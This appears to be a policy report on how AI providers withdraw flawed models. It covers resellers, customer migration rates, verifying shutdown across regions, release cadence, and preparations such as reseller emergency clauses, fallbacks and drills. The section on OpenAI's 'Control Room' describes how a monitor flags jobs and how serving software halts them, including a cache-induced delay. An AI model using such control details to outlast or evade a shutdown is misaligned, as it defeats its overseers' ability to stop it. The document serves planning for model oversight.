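The provider knows less about resellers' customers. AWS holds the traffic data for Bedrock. It presumably reports sales to Anthropic, but those figures may not show which regions or programs still use a snapshot. When another company resells access to Bedrock, AWS may see only that company's account. APIYI (2026), which resells access to AI models, was supplying Fable 5 through Bedrock in June, and AWS probably saw all its customers as a single buyer. APIYI stopped supplying the model about an hour after AWS posted its notice, and the error its customers then received came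 from Bedrock's software.

The best public data on how customers leave old models comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can switch models by changing one line of text. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) tracked the weekly sales of each model version there. A typical frontier version lost half of its share of the market's revenue within 12 weeks of its launch phase. But the market was growing about twelvefold a year, so the median frontier version still on sale after a year had lost about 91% of its market share and only 8% of its revenue. Prices seldom changed, so these versions were probably used nearly as much as before. A provider therefore has to compare a flawed model's traffic with its traffic on the day the provider decided to withdraw it. Measuring it as a share of the company's total traffic would make a growing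 company's withdrawal look almost complete when use of the model had barely fallen.

Customers also leave at different speeds depending on what they use the model for. A frontier version's share halved in nine weeks in programming and in seven months in role-play, but did not fall at all in translation. A provider that relied on its experience with coding tools would greatly underestimate how long companion apps take to leave.

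The same data is least reliable for the last few percent of use, which determine the 95% point. OpenRouter lists only the ten models each application uses most, so an old version can drop off the list while the application is still using it. The data also leaves out large companies with negotiated contracts, and Zhang and colleagues expect businesses that have validated a model to move more slowly.

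The dates of past withdrawals can be hard to collect. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026) compiled release and retirement dates for the commercial models used in computational linguistics papers. Providers' current pages no longer listed some of these dates, so the paper used archived Google documentation or the date usually given for the model.

### Checking that the model is gone

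An announcement is weak evidence that a model has been turned off. Seventy minutes after AWS posted its notice in June, Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) still listed the incident as ongoing, with the status "monitoring".

The simplest way to check whether a model is still available is to send it a request. When Fable 5 returned to Bedrock, test requests by the engineer at Classmethod sometimes failed even where AWS listed the model as active. During a withdrawal, a model no longer listed might still respond through a forgotten route. The provider should therefore test every combination of name, region and route. A snapshot with two names, six regions and three routes needs 36 requests, which a script can send in a minute or two. Each fine-tuned version has its own name and needs its own test.

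A failed request proves only that the account that sent it has lost access, since other customers may have private arrangements or dedicated capacity. The provider needs the server logs to see whether the old weights have processed any requests. If the weights are still loaded and only the public name is blocked, a week without requests is not enough to show that use has ended, because some programs run once a month or once a quarter. Failed requests are also worth counting because they identify customers who still need help.

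A platform may also forward requests for the flawed model to a newer one, so a successful response doesn't prove that the flawed model is still running. Kim describes research that identifies the model behind a service from how its answers to trivial prompts vary. A provider could use this method to check a reseller's own-brand product, though it might struggle to distinguish the flawed snapshot from a closely related model.

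The provider should ask each reseller whose copies it can't inspect to confirm in writing when the model last answered a request in each region, which dedicated deployments remain, and which companies resell the model further. It should also search its own contracts for private arrangements. OpenAI handles dedicated capacity through its sales team, so its sales records may be more complete than its engineers' records.

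OraCore's *A 90-minute takedown turns AI ops into crisis*, a developer's blog post about the June shutdown, adds background jobs and stored answers as two easily overlooked places. A product that reuses the model's saved answers can keep showing flawed ones long after the model has been withdrawn.

The weights may also outlast the withdrawal. Anthropic has committed to preserving its retired models for the long term and hopes to make them publicly available again someday. It should keep a record of the flaw with the weights, so that nobody later restores a dangerous model along with the harmless ones.

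### From 35 seconds to six months

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system, announced in November 2026, that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop a job, the fastest published stopping time for a model. The system covers the company's research work, such as training and testing, but not customers' requests.

A monitoring system flags a job and sends its identification number to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from a model, the serving software checks whether the job is still allowed to run and refuses the request if it isn't. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), the 35-second delay comes from a cache, a temporary store of earlier permissions that can be slightly out of date. OpenAI is trying to remove this delay. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the serving software refuses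 every request until Control Room is working again. OpenAI serves its customers through a more centralised system with its own means of taking a model down, but 凤凰网 doesn't report how long that takes.

| Case | Time | In days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI stops a research job after a decision | At most 35 seconds | 0.0004 |
| AWS announces the request to revoke Fable 5, after the government's order | 4 h 5 min | 0.17 |
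| APIYI stops reselling Fable 5, after the same order | 5 h 4 min | 0.21 |
| Anthropic retires Claude Sonnet 4.5 on its own platforms, after notice | 61 days | 61 |
| AWS retires Claude Sonnet 4 on Bedrock, after notice | 183 days | 183 |

The longest of these times is about 450,000 times the shortest, and hardly any of the difference comes from the computers. When OpenAI stops a research job, it owns the servers, the model and the work being stopped. In June, several companies had to act, but a government order settled whether they should. A planned retirement takes months because customers were promised that time.

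None of these times include how long the company took to decide, which can be much longer than the stop itself. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI adopted a rule in August to halt a flagged process if nobody clears the alert within 30 minutes. That is about 50 times as long as Control Room needs, but it limits how long a decision can take. A similar rule for released models would be harder to accept, since a false alarm would disrupt paying customers. It also wouldn't help with a flaw that nobody has noticed, like the January break-in that Anthropic found seven months later.

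### Whether the next release can replace a withdrawal

Some people argue that AI companies can safely release imperfect models because they can fix flaws as they appear. How well this works depends partly on how often new models come out.

| Anthropic's models | Release dates in 2026 | Days between releases |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, 5.1, 5.2 | 9 June, 1 September, 9 November | 84, 69 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7, 4.8, 5, 5.5 | 5 February, 16 April, 28 May, 24 July, 22 September | 70, 42, 57, 60 |

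AWS's launch announcements confirm the first two Fable dates. The third date and the Opus dates follow from Anthropic's retirement list, which gives each of these models an earliest retirement date one year after its release. OpenAI's releases can be further apart. Its GPT-5 snapshot is dated 7 August 2025, and its GPT-5.1 snapshot is dated 13 November 2025, 98 days later.

These intervals partly support the argument. A provider that discovers a flaw today can probably train a correction into a model that comes out within about three months, and a classifier can give partial protection until then. Customers who have 60 days to leave the old snapshot may be able to move straight to the corrected model. Many would try it quickly, judging by OpenRouter, where a new frontier version typically became one of an application's ten most-used models within a week of its arrival.

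But customers often add the new model without dropping the old one. Zhang and colleagues estimate that only about two-thirds of the eventual shift in market share happens within two months of a change in the available models, and developers keep a version on sale for a median of 16 months. In early December, Anthropic was still serving 18 models on its own platforms, two of them already deprecated. If a flaw came from a training method they all shared, Anthropic would still have 17 or 18 older models to check and perhaps withdraw after releasing a corrected Fable.

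Frequent releases can also make withdrawals overlap. Suppose a provider released a model every 77 days, about the average for Fable, and later had to withdraw each one on the schedule in the worked example. With a 270-day tail, three or four withdrawals would be in progress at any time, and customers would be testing a replacement that the provider was already planning to remove.

The argument is therefore much stronger for repairs than for withdrawals. Fast releases shorten the wait for a good replacement, but the flawed model stays in use until someone switches it off or the last customer leaves. That may be acceptable for a mild flaw, but when a jailbreak gives attackers a real advantage, a corrected model does little good while the old snapshot is still for sale.

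### Which preparations save the most time

In 2023, O'Brien and colleagues urged developers to get better at removing models quickly and to reduce the harm that a removal causes. The worked example can show where that effort would help. Suppose the 10% in the last group consists of 6% from fine-tuned models and 4% from firms awaiting approval. Each row makes one change to the original example, except the last, which combines all four.

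| Preparation | Mean | 95% point | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88 days | Day 270 | Longest exposure to the flaw |
| Resellers must stop within a day | 43 days | Day 270 | Customers lose a guaranteed end date |
| Firms have an approved fallback and leave by day 60 | 80 days | Day 270 | Testing and maintaining a second model |
| Notice on the provider's API falls to 30 days | 81 days | Day 270 | More broken products |
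| No fine-tuning, so those customers pin the base and leave by day 60 | 76 days | Day 183 | Customers lose specialised models |
| All four, with everyone but alias and reseller customers leaving by day 30 | 11 days | Day 30 | All of the above |

**Emergency clauses with resellers** reduce the mean withdrawal time most, because resellers' customers account for a large share of the traffic and have a long notice period. AWS's terms for GPT-6.1 Sol already work this way, but they don't guarantee a minimum availability date. A cautious bank might therefore choose a model that has such a date and is harder to withdraw, unless every model came with the same clause.

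**Tested fallback models** make a sudden shutdown less harmful, which should also make a provider more willing to order one. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Anthropic has built part of the necessary system by having Fable 5 fall back to Opus 4.8, although customers can choose a refusal instead. The drawbacks are that the older model gives weaker answers and that the provider needs spare computing capacity for a sudden rush to it.

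Software that can switch models is not enough by itself; somebody also has to have tested the second model and set the program to switch automatically. Some programs send their requests through an extra layer that can pass them to different models. Kim found that 70% of the moves in such programs came after the shutdown date, compared with 72% in programs without the layer. Kim also writes that an existing layer makes the repair smaller, but the study's medians are 20 added lines of code with a layer and 8 without. The programs with a layer may have been more complicated.

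**Shutdown drills** would help with the hours after a decision, which the table does not cover. OraCore proposes that teams practice turning a model off each quarter and time themselves, and wants every team to know how to do this in under ten minutes. It offers no evidence that drills work. The nearest evidence is Kim's comparison of 85 projects that went through more than one model retirement. They were just as likely to move late the second time, but the typical late repair came 22 days after the shutdown, down from 45 the first time. Practice may therefore speed up repairs without making people prepare earlier, though the sample is too small to rule out a modest effect on preparation.

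A withdrawal drill on a live model breaks real products, but a provider could avoid this by using a model name that only test accounts can call. It would ask every reseller to disable that name one evening, without warning, and record how long each took in each region. This would test the phone numbers, contracts and permissions that slow a real withdrawal, but not customers' own software. No provider appears to have published results from such a drill.

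Lawmakers may eventually require some of this. In August, *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, mentioned growing efforts in Congress to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill. Such a law would have to cover the companies that run the servers as well as the developer, because a switch held only by the developer would not reach the copies on Bedrock.

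**Shorter notice for risky models** is possible under OpenAI's policy, which lets it retire a preview model on about two weeks' notice. In practice, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic seems to give its riskier models less time. OpenAI gave 88 days' notice for `gpt-5.5-cyber-preview`, its preview model for cybersecurity. Anthropic deprecated Claude Mythos Preview, which it had released only to selected partners, on 9 June 2026 and had not set a retirement date six months later. Anthropic also gives Fable 5.2 the same one-year minimum life as the small Claude Haiku 5.5.

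This caution is reasonable because, in Kim's figures, shorter notice goes with more late moves. In the worked example, halving the notice on the provider's API would cut average exposure by only about seven days, because the customers it affects were already among the faster to leave. Shorter notice makes more sense for a model with few customers, or one whose buyers agreed to it when they signed up.

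**Limits on fine-tuning** are the only change in the table that moves the 95% point by itself. They reduce the slowest group to 4% of traffic, just below the 5% that the measure excludes. In the emergency version of the example, the same limits would cut the 95% point from day 270 to about five hours. AWS and OpenAI already restrict fine-tuning, though neither presents this as a way to speed up withdrawals.

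Replacing a model takes more work for customers who have fine-tuned it. In Kim's sample, moving an application with a fine-tuned model took a median of 693 added lines of code, compared with 6 for an application that used only prompts. The first figure is rough because only 62 of the 3,931 moves involved fine-tuning, but the difference is clear. A provider could reduce this work by allowing fine-tuning only after a base model has been in general use for several months. Customers would have to build on a slightly older model, but the provider would have time to find the worst flaws before anyone fine-tuned it.
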